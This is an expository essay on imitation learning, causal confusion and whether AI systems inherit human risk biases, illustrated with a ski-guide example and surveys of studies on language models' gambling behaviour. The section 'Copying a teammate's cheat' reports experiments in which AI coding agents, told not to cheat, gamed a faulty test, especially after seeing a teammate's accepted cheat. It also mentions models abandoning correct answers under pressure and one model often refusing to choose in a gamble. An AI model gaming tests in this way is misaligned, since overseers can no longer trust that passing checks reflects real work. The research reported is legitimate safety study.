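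Sometimes it is enough to leave out the misleading input. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (November 2026) added a small correction network to robots that had already learned a task. The network learns from the moments when a human operator takes over, and its output adjusts the robot's intended action. Including that intended action among the network's inputs was harmful, though it seems a natural choice. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time alone, 95.0% with the correction network, and 40.0% when the network also received the intended action.

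On a real robot that plugged connectors into sockets, two hours of human takeovers raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the original policy on data from the same amount of human effort raised it to 20.0%, so part of the gain came from the new data. Each figure comes from 30 attempts.

Guo and colleagues prove that a correction network with the intended action among its inputs faces the same problem as a policy that learns the operator's actions from scratch. They argue that no amount of data removes the shortcut in their case, but the network could solve that problem with enough takeovers, so the harm still depends on having little data, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. Guo and colleagues call the whole family of causal confusions "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" and note that each form has so far needed its own fix or repeated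 questions to an expert.

Fixing causal confusion could make a policy inherit a human bias more faithfully, because none of these methods corrects the demonstrators' judgment. Eye tracking and markers make a policy rely on whatever people relied on, which helps only if those people had good reasons. If skiers look at old tracks and take them as a sign of safety, training on their gaze would teach the policy to rely on them too. People can also mark only the influences they know about, and McCammon thinks that people mostly follow heuristic traps without noticing.

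### A careful guide and a reckless learner

Now suppose that the real cause is missing from the recordings, like the ski guide's unrecorded morning snow test in the earlier example. This time the guide is careful but not perfect. She can feel whether the snow is stable, which it is on 80% of days, and she skis on 95% of the stable days and 5% of the unstable ones. Without that information, the learner sees skiing on

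0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

or 77% of days. A policy that samples its actions at this rate also skis on 77% of the unstable days. The guide was on unstable snow on 1% of all days, and the policy is there on 15.4%. It did not inherit this from her. Both ski equally often overall, so a comparison of their totals would reveal nothing.

A partial substitute for the missing information helps somewhat. Suppose the learner also receives a forecast that is favourable on 90% of stable days and 30% of unstable ones. It then skis on about 88% of days with a favourable forecast and 38% of other days, which means it skis on 53% of unstable days. This is better than the 77% without a forecast, but still more than ten times the guide's rate.

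Weihs and colleagues, whose averaging result predicts the 77%, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. The student may also fail to learn sensible behaviour that the teacher never needed. In one of their examples, a goal lies at one end of a corridor, and the teacher knows which end. The student starts in the middle and sees only nearby squares, so it should walk to one end and turn back if the goal is not there. But the teacher always walks straight to the goal, which is on the left half the time, so the student learns to move left or right at random at each step until it sees an end. If each end is ten squares away and the student can see one square ahead, seeing an end takes 81 steps on average instead of nine.

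The guide's recordings have the same shortcoming. Someone who could not feel the snow might dig a test pit or stay off the slope, but the recordings don't show this because the guide never has to do it. Weihs and colleagues address this problem by having the student imitate the teacher only where the student's own inputs are enough to reproduce the teacher's action. Elsewhere, the student learns by trial and error from rewards, which for skiing would require a realistic simulator.

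They also found that students learned better from teachers whose view was closer to their own. If a policy will have only a map and a forecast, guides who decide from the same information would therefore be better demonstrators than guides on the snow.

### Finding out where the risk came from

A learner's risky behaviour is not enough to show that its demonstrators were biased. To investigate the cause, researchers can compare how both respond to the same changes. The table shows what to expect if the policy skis too readily where there are old tracks.

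| Test | Skiers wrongly trust tracks | Learner alone relies on tracks | Learner lacks information about the snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove tracks and keep everything else the same | Skiers and learner both change their choice | Only the learner changes its choice | Skiers do not change; the learner does if tracks went along with stable snow |
| Give the skiers only the learner's inputs | They take the same risk | They avoid the risk | They become more careful or ask about the snow |
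| Add snow stability to the learner's inputs and retrain | Much of the risk can remain | Some of the risk can remain | Most of the risk disappears |

For the first test, researchers could show guides and the policy the same pictures of slopes, with tracks added to a random half. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, developed a related method for simulators. They set the starting conditions at random and check which inputs and which of the demonstrator's actions vary with them. The learner then ignores any input that shows no sign of influencing the demonstrator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never discards an input that does influence the demonstrator. It would therefore keep the tracks if skiers respond to them, whether or not they should. The method also does not deal with information hidden from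 the learner, such as honking that a human driver hears but a learner with only a camera does not.

Retraining without the suspect input, as Guo and colleagues did, shows whether that input causes the problem, but not where the error originated. A policy that no longer receives tracks as input will stop responding to them, whether its reliance on them came from the skiers or arose during learning.

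For the second test, the guide has to decide from the learner's inputs alone. Taking her to the places the policy reached and asking what to do there, as DAgger does, is not enough, because she can still feel the snow and her new answers would depend on the same information the learner lacks. If she refuses to ski when given only the learner's inputs, or wants to test the snow first, the recklessness probably did not come from her. People may be more cautious in answering such questions than on a real slope, so a careful answer is weaker evidence than a reckless one.

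The causes can also occur together, and retraining can show how much each contributes. If engineers gave the learner a reliable measure of snow stability, it should ski on 5% of unstable days, as the guide does, instead of 77%. Only that 5% could be inherited from her, and it might reflect occasional slips, misjudgements or risks she knowingly accepted.

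## Language models and human patterns of risky choice

Unlike a recording of a ski guide, which contains her choices, the text that a language model mostly learns from describes choices far more often than it records them. In pretraining, the first stage, engineers train a neural network to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes the result as a network that gives a probability to every possible next word, based on the words before it. Pretraining is behavioural cloning in which the preceding text is the situation and the next word is the action.

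For a language model, the demonstrators are writers, and they demonstrate writing. Someone who skis a dangerous slope and posts about it shows how skiers write about such slopes. The post may leave out any doubts the skier had at the top, and people who turned back may post nothing. But avalanche manuals recommend more caution than many skiers show. A model that predicted all this text perfectly could produce a boastful trip report in one context and a sober warning in another.

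Later training narrows this range. Engineers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. People or other models then rate its answers, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. Some reinforcement learning instead uses automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and needs no human examples.

### A model trained on ten million choices

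Centaur is the most direct evidence that a language model can learn how people choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created it by fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on text records of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained it to predict only people's responses, not the instructions around them.

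Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the fine-tuning 0.58, and specialised models from psychology 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Llama's training text contained a great deal about people, so its weaker score suggests that text leaves out much of how people choose. However, the fine-tuning also taught Centaur the format of the experiments.

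Centaur also reproduced differences between people. One task distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever earned a reward, and Centaur's simulated runs included both types and mixtures of the two. Centaur can do this, unlike a policy with no memory, because its input includes all of the simulated person's earlier choices.

That history may also explain some of its success. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. When the researchers deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the choices, it still did so on two. People's successive answers often follow a pattern, and a model can use that pattern to predict the next answer without the task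 description, much as a copycat driving policy repeats the driver's last action. But Centaur predicted best with the original text, so the instructions helped.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism behind it. A model can reproduce people's risk-taking without reproducing the mechanism that causes it, so this objection doesn't rule out inherited biases. However, the lack of a proposed mechanism makes it harder to predict what Centaur would do in situations unlike the experiments. Its average scores also cover many kinds of task, including memory and learning, so they don't show how faithfully it reproduces choices between gambles.

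### Where a model's biases come from

Binz and colleagues built Centaur to imitate people, but ordinary language models also show some human-like biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage of training produces these biases. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own fine-tuning data and each other's, with three random seeds per combination.

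They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to paired prompts. To test for anchoring, for example, one prompt asks the model to choose an allocation, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The biases should be similar among models with the same fine-tuning data if they came from fine-tuning, and among models with the same pretrained base if they came from pretraining.

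Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured how clearly the groups separated, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But even a score of 0.104 means the groups overlap a lot. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so the experiment cannot show that the training text caused the difference.

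One bias that bears directly on risk is the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores match the human bias, T5 scored 0.09 before its original fine-tuning and 0.17 afterwards. OLMo, which had also learned from human text, went from zero to −0.13.

Studies of other biases disagree about which stage of training matters most. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed social biases, such as stereotypes, through more than 780 saved versions of models and found that they appeared very early in pretraining and mostly persisted. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to the later stages. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the measured proportion of bias rose from 35.8% after fine-tuning on examples to 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after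 reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A finding about stereotypes is therefore weak evidence about which stage shapes a model's attitude to risk.

The cleanest test would be to pretrain two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how people handle risk, but Itzhak and colleagues consider repeated pretraining too costly. Fine-tuning is cheaper, and in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion. Its choices closely matched the targets, so a model can acquire a risk attitude through training. But the targets came from a formula, so the experiment does not show how much of people's risk attitudes a model would pick up.

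### How current models gamble

Early researchers found several human-like errors in GPT-3, but some had weakened or vanished by the time of ChatGPT, according to the survey in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). Newer models have moved further from people on simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount of imaginary tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. They raised the sure amount from 5 to 15 and recorded where each model switched to it. A model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff switches between 9 and 10, at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

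Most people give up some average payoff for certainty, so the newer models resemble them less than GPT-4.1 did. Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and act on it. Most of the older models also calculated it and rarely got it wrong, but they more often let details of the scenario outweigh it. Among sampled answers that chose the higher average payoff, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

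Some of the caution returned when the stakes rose or the tokens belonged to a person.

| Model | Average payoff given up for certainty, $10 gamble | Same, $10 million gamble | Switching point, model's own tokens | Switching point, a person's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 9.50 | 9.10 |
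| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | about 8% | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral | 10.44 | 9.58 |

People also become more cautious as real stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models learned this from human text or from later training that encourages caution.

Rewording the question hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. The newer Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. In a scenario about how independently an AI may act, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first, compared with 1% when the sure option came first.

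All these gambles had even odds. People often give small probabilities too much or too little weight, and avalanche risk is usually a small chance of an enormous loss. A model's neutrality toward even-odds gambles is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a dangerous slope.

Buchanan and Foster's results look quite different. All twelve of their models were risk-averse when choosing between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. This may explain part of the difference, because Mikaelson and colleagues found that early models were closer to risk-neutral when they reasoned in writing. The strength of the models' preferences also depended on irrelevant details, such as an option's place in the list or the presence of a third option that was clearly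 worse.

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) gave similar tests to 547 people and 54 models, and kept the 29 models that answered competently and consistently enough. These models were slightly more cautious than the people and varied less. They often treated small gambles as arithmetic problems, and differences among the models appeared only at stakes of $1,000 or more.

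Fish and colleagues also collected people's own dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career, and measured how risky the models' advice was. The models' choices between gambles did not predict their advice, but their answers to a questionnaire designed for people did. When asked how likely they were to take a skydiving class, Grok 4.20 answered 6 out of 7 and GPT-5.6 Terra answered 3. Grok's advice was also about four times as likely as GPT-5.6 Terra's to get the riskier rating. Grok attributed its skydiving answer to a personality drawn to exploration. Developers can train a model towards such a personality, so its boldness may not reflect how bold people are on average.

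The riskiness of the models' advice did not detectably depend on how much risk the person asking was willing to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss AI agents that represent a user and copy that user's attitude to risk. These models did not copy users' attitudes by default, although a written dilemma may reveal little about its writer's attitude to risk.

### Overconfidence and the people who rate answers

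A model can also take a bad risk because it overestimates its chance of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimated chance of success averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

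The model's estimates were still informative, because a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The way the model chose the problems probably also makes it look more overconfident than it is. If some of its estimates are too high and others too low, a list of problems with high estimates will include a disproportionate number of overestimates.

Models do better on questions with known answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and compared their stated confidence with their results. Two models did better than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

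The people who rate models' answers may be partly responsible for the models' overconfidence. Suppose raters who cannot check the facts compare a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, and prefer the confident version 60% of the time. Training on these ratings makes confident wording more likely on every question, including those the model usually gets wrong.

Now suppose the raters notice half of the wrong answers and prefer the hedged version whenever they do. On questions that the model gets right 90% of the time, they would prefer the confident version

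0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.57

or 57% of the time. On questions that it gets right 60% of the time, the figure falls to 48%. These ratings would teach the model to hedge where it is often wrong. The effect of raters therefore depends heavily on how well they can check answers, and giving less weight to unreliable ratings could reduce the harm.

The evidence that raters teach models to be overconfident is indirect. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* found that bias grew during later training, which is consistent with this explanation. But the study did not single out overconfidence, and bias kept growing when automatic checks supplied the reward instead of raters. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues, but does not test, that models learn from text how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. Leading models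 are usually trained on ratings, so the two well-calibrated models in *ConfidenceBench* are some evidence that such training need not ruin calibration.

None of these studies varied only how confident an answer sounded and recorded which version raters preferred. To test the explanation fully, researchers would also need to compare the same model's calibration before and after training on those ratings.

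### Copying a teammate's cheat

People also take risks because others do, and McCammon found that trained skiers passed more danger signs after meeting other parties. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents copy one another's rule-breaking. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, each of which received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

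Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This resembles social proof, people's tendency to treat what others do as a guide to what is acceptable. Vaid cites research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. The agents also responded to approval. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A teammate's warning in the team chat also reduced cheating, but mainly if it concerned a cheat that the record had not marked as accepted. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

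Other results suggest that much of the effect was not social. Of 68 agents that worked alone with an empty record but read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. The cheat also showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which may be why 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat even though an AI reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case.

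Agents could behave exactly as people do without having learned conformity from them. Pretraining rewards a model for using anything in the preceding text that helps predict what comes next, so the model can learn to continue a pattern whether or not the writers were conformists. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks also rewards code that passes tests.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied a related tendency of models to abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In most models, they traced it largely to a few components already present after pretraining. Reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in almost every comparison. But a model could learn this tendency without any example of a person giving in to pressure, because following answers stated in ordinary text improves prediction if those answers are usually right.

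Models also differ greatly, although they all learn from human text. Showing GPT-4.1 a single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. The ranking may not hold in other settings, because another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The basic instructions named no penalty for cheating, so the experiments measure willingness to break a rule more than willingness to risk a loss.

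None of these experiments tests whether a model learns to seek status from demonstrations. Vaid varied whether the record accepted a cheat, but did not test whether agents cheated to raise their standing. Some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios put an AI's reputation or influence at stake, but they measure how cautiously the AI gambles with them, not whether it seeks higher status than others.

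Researchers could test this by adapting the survey by Mannberg and colleagues. They would record skiers' choices with and without an audience, then fine-tune one copy of a model on the choices of positional skiers and another on those of the rest. Both copies would choose between the gentle Field and the steep Bowl, and would sometimes be told that friends will hear about the choice. If an audience made only the first copy more likely to choose the Bowl, that copy would have learned from the skiers to take risks for status.

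## Inferring goals from people whose errors are modelled

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act rationally apart from random noise, so it treats an error that most skiers share as a preference. Bounded-rationality models are meant to prevent this by explicitly describing how people go wrong. With the right description, a machine could learn from reckless descents that people enjoy steep snow, without concluding that they accept a high risk of being buried in an avalanche.

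### How an assumed error changes the inference

Suppose a skier chooses a steep slope over a gentle one. She enjoys the steep run more, by an amount r that the learner doesn't know. An avalanche would cost her 1,000 on the same scale and has a 1% chance of happening, so the danger takes an average of 10 off the value of the steep run. To keep the example small, r is either 4 or 12, and the learner starts out thinking both equally likely. With β = 0.5, the noisily rational model gives

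P(steep | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5(r − 10)))

which is 5% if r is 4 and 73% if r is 12. After one steep descent, Bayes' rule raises the probability that r is 12 to 94%, and the average estimate of r to 11.5. This is more than 10, so a machine that planned with this estimate would also ski the slope.

Now suppose she wrongly believes that the chance of an avalanche is 1 in 1,000. She then subtracts only 1 for the danger in the formula, instead of 10. She would probably ski the slope with either value of r, so the machine learns little about r from her descent. The average estimate of r is now 8.4. When the machine plans, it uses the true danger of 10 and chooses the gentle slope.

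Short-sightedness can have the same effect. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, divides the weight of a consequence d steps away by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and the dangerous part of the run is nine steps away, the skier gives the danger a tenth of its true weight. If the danger were at the very top, the short-sighted skier would give it full weight, while the misinformed skier would still give it only a tenth.

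People may also know the odds but give them the wrong weight. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, describes this with a weighting function such as

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ = 0.7, a skier treats a 1% danger as if it were 3.8%, so one who skis anyway must like steep runs a great deal.

| Model of the skier | Weight of the danger | Skis steep if r = 4 | Skis steep if r = 12 | Chance that r = 12 after one steep run | Average estimate of r |
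|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 10 | 5% | 73% | 94% | 11.5 |
| Believes the chance is 0.1% | 1 | 82% | 99.6% | 55% | 8.4 |
| Short-sighted, danger nine steps away | 1 | 82% | 99.6% | 55% | 8.4 |
| Treats 1% as 3.8% | 38 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 98% | 11.9 |

The last model makes the steep run almost impossible for either value of r, which the learner should treat as evidence that the model is wrong or that r can be larger than 12. Even a learner that assumes the skier holds a false belief would not attribute every descent to that belief. If the misinformed skier chose the steep slope ten times out of ten, the chance that r is 12 would rise to 88%, and the machine would ski it too.

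Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, extend this approach to decisions with many steps. A rational planner calculates the value V of a situation s from the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and γ sets how much the future counts. Each kind of error changes one part of the equation. Random error softens the maximum, short-sightedness lowers γ, and loss aversion transforms the reward. An illusion of control raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results to sum to one. With n = 1.5, a 1% chance of an avalanche shrinks to about 0.1%, which is the false belief in the table.

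### Drivers at a yellow light

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, applied prospect theory to robots that work around people. In their opening example, a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver, whose light is yellow. If the driver accelerates, they have a 95% chance of making the light. Making it saves a little time, but missing it could mean a ticket or a collision, so the rational choice here is to stop. If the car models the driver as noisily rational, it predicts a stop and turns left, whereas a model that allows for risk-seeking predicts that the driver will accelerate, so the car waits.

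Besides weighting the probabilities, prospect theory transforms the rewards:

v(R) = R^α for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^α for losses

An exponent α below 1 makes large amounts count for less than their full size, and λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains. Kwon and colleagues also allow a separate exponent for losses. The model weights the transformed rewards by the distorted probabilities, sums them, and puts the total into the usual formula for noisy choice.

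Suppose making the light is worth 1, failing is worth −30 and stopping is worth 0. Accelerating is then worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 on average, and a noisily rational driver with β = 1 does it 37% of the time. Prospect theory makes this driver more cautious when its parameters follow the pattern usually reported in people. With λ = 2, α = 0.9 and δ = 0.7, the value of accelerating falls to about −3.9 and the driver accelerates only 2% of the time. Prospect theory can also describe a driver who usually accelerates, but this requires less typical settings. With λ = 0.5, α = 0.7 and undistorted probabilities, the value is about +0.7 and the driver accelerates 66% of the time.

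The people in the experiments were cautious too. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 online participants to imagine returning a rental car as a light turned yellow. Running the red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light, how they described that chance, and whether people had to answer within eight seconds. In every condition, most people stopped. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of a red light was 95%, but the worse one when it was 5%. When one option was clearly better, people picked it 93% of the time.

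The prospect-theory model fitted people's choices much better than the noisily rational model when the chance of a red light was 5%, and about equally well when it was 95%. Part of this advantage comes from the form of the models. If the payoffs are known, a noisily rational model can never give the worse of two options a probability above 50%, so it can't match people's choices when most of them choose that option. The prospect-theory model also has six adjustable numbers instead of one. Some participants may also have stopped because they dislike running red lights, whatever the fine. The prospect-theory model has no term for that, so fitting it to their choices would treat this dislike as a distorted view of the odds or the payoffs.

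In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. In the workshop version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues report that 84% of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, people chose it in 75% of trials. A robot that modelled people as noisily rational kept reaching for the cup its partner wanted. When the robot used the prospect-theory model instead, the ten laboratory participants finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

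The robot only needed to predict its partner, so it didn't matter whether the partner's caution was a mistake. It would have mattered if the robot had been choosing a tower on someone's behalf. The robot would then build the unstable tower if it treated the caution as an error, and the stable one if it treated the caution as the person's attitude to risk. Giving up one point in 21 for certainty is a reasonable choice.

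The study by Kwon and colleagues has two limitations as a guide to learning from reckless skiers. It tested suboptimally aggressive drivers only in simulation. It also gave the robot the rewards and probabilities and inferred the distortion, whereas a learner trained on skiers has to infer their reward.

### Plans that change along the way

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers goals, false beliefs and impatience together. In one example, a simulated character sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Hyperbolic discounting explains this because the doughnut becomes more tempting as it gets closer. In three such walks, the character ended up at doughnut shops twice and at the café once, after a detour that avoided temptation. A model that ignored impatience inferred a preference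 for doughnuts. The new model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Because the judges were interpreting the character's behaviour rather than their own, their agreement shows that the inference is plausible but not that it is right.

People's choices can also depend on how their day has gone, which most reward models ignore. Suppose a skier wants one memorable run before going home. In the afternoon, she takes the gentle slope if her morning was good and the steep one if it was poor. If half of her mornings are good, a learner that only looks at her afternoon runs sees her choose each slope half the time. It concludes that she values them equally or chooses at random, although she follows a consistent rule.

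According to *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), people who are sensitive to risk are likely to base their choices partly on how much reward they have already collected. The paper therefore proposes a model in which the person's policy depends on the current situation and that running total. Muni and colleagues prove that standard imitation learning methods fail to capture all the policies that are optimal for someone sensitive to risk. Lazzati and Metelli note that Muni and colleagues do not present an algorithm to fix this. Either way, the skier's recordings would have to include the morning, to show how much reward the skier had already collected.

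### Learning the errors from data

Describing every human error by hand seems hopeless, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from behaviour. They used a neural network to represent the demonstrator's planning process, which takes in a map and a reward and produces a policy. Behaviour alone does not determine both a person's goals and their errors, so they had to add assumptions. In one version, the learner used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how the demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new tasks. In the other, it had no known rewards but started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together.

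All the demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids. Their errors included short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence, with and without random noise. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. On average, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the method without them 86.4%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed an optimal demonstrator. The method without known rewards scored close to zero when it lacked the optimal starting point, so it depended almost entirely on the assumption that people plan reasonably well.

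However, a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the gain from learning the demonstrator's errors. Their results are more mixed. The exact planner did well when demonstrators made no random errors, but when they were noisily rational it scored only 8.7%, while both learned planners scored about 91%.

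Learning the errors helped least with overconfidence, the error closest to that of a skier who underestimates avalanches. For overconfident demonstrators without noise, the method with known rewards scored 82.1%, below the 87.5% from wrongly assuming they were optimal. This is probably because overconfident agents took dangerous routes but still headed for the best squares, so a learner could identify the best square and plan its own safe route there. This works less well for skiing, where people often want to ski the dangerous slope itself.

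In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. On the grid tasks designed by Shah and colleagues, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator, including the overconfident ones. The disadvantage of using an approximate planner can therefore be avoided if enough known rewards are available.

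The method was also tested on simulated robot arms. In one experiment, the training examples only showed the arm reaching towards a goal, without picking anything up. The method inferred rewards from these gestures, and robots trained on those rewards picked up an object and moved it 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. Ordinary imitation made no progress towards the goal.

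These results needed a lot of labelled data. The researchers used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true rewards. With only 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the arm made almost no progress on picking up and placing objects when the demonstrations were very poor. When the labels did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the learned reward sometimes had loopholes the robot could exploit.

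The true rewards were known because all the demonstrations were scripted. To apply the method to skiers, researchers would need many descents for which they already knew how much each skier valued the run and feared an avalanche. The method also assumes that people's errors follow the same pattern in training and in use. If it learned from beginners who misjudge snow, it would infer the wrong goals for experts who judge snow well and accept the danger.

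### When errors reveal more

A known error can make behaviour more informative. Suppose the chance of an avalanche in the earlier example were 10%, which would lower the value of the steep run by 100. A well-informed skier would avoid the steep run whether r was 4 or 12, so the learner would find out nothing about r. A skier who believed the chance was 1% would choose the steep run 5% of the time if r was 4 and 73% of the time if r was 12. If the learner knew about her false belief, it could use her choice to infer how much she likes steep runs.

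Chan and colleagues simulated learners on 20 small random decision problems. For every kind of error but one, there was at least one setting at which the learner inferred the reward better than it could from a rational demonstrator. The exception was the distortion of gains and losses, the error closest to prospect theory.

Another simulation used drivers merging into traffic who differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead all merged the same way, so the learner's probability for each of four possible rewards stayed close to its initial 25%. Drivers who planned only a short way ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. When the learner's model included this short planning horizon, it typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50%.

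*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for yes-or-no decisions in which people trade one type of mistake against another, such as skiing a slope that avalanches and avoiding one that would have held. The more uncertain the decisions, the easier it is to identify how people weigh the two mistakes, even if they decide imperfectly. A guide's choices on mornings when the avalanche danger is unclear should therefore reveal more about her attitude to risk than her choices on obviously safe or dangerous mornings.

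These benefits depend on the learner knowing what error the demonstrator makes. When Chan and colleagues modelled their error-prone demonstrators as noisily rational, the learner often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. The same happens in the first skiing example if r is really 4 and the skier underestimates the danger. A learner that assumes the skier is noisily rational lowers its probability that r is 4 from 50% to 6%.

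An approximate model of the error may be enough. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. If the skier believes the chance of an avalanche is 0.1% and the learner assumes she believes it is 0.2%, the average estimate of r is 8.6 instead of 8.4, and the learner still chooses the gentle slope.

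### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, as in steering. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions only in extremely narrow ranges around the recorded actions. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

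The encouraging result limits the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, in the situations the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the probability of a recorded action depends on the reward. The result holds only if c is above zero for both the person and the model, a condition called strong log-concavity. Under this condition, a better model of the person always lowers the limit on the error.

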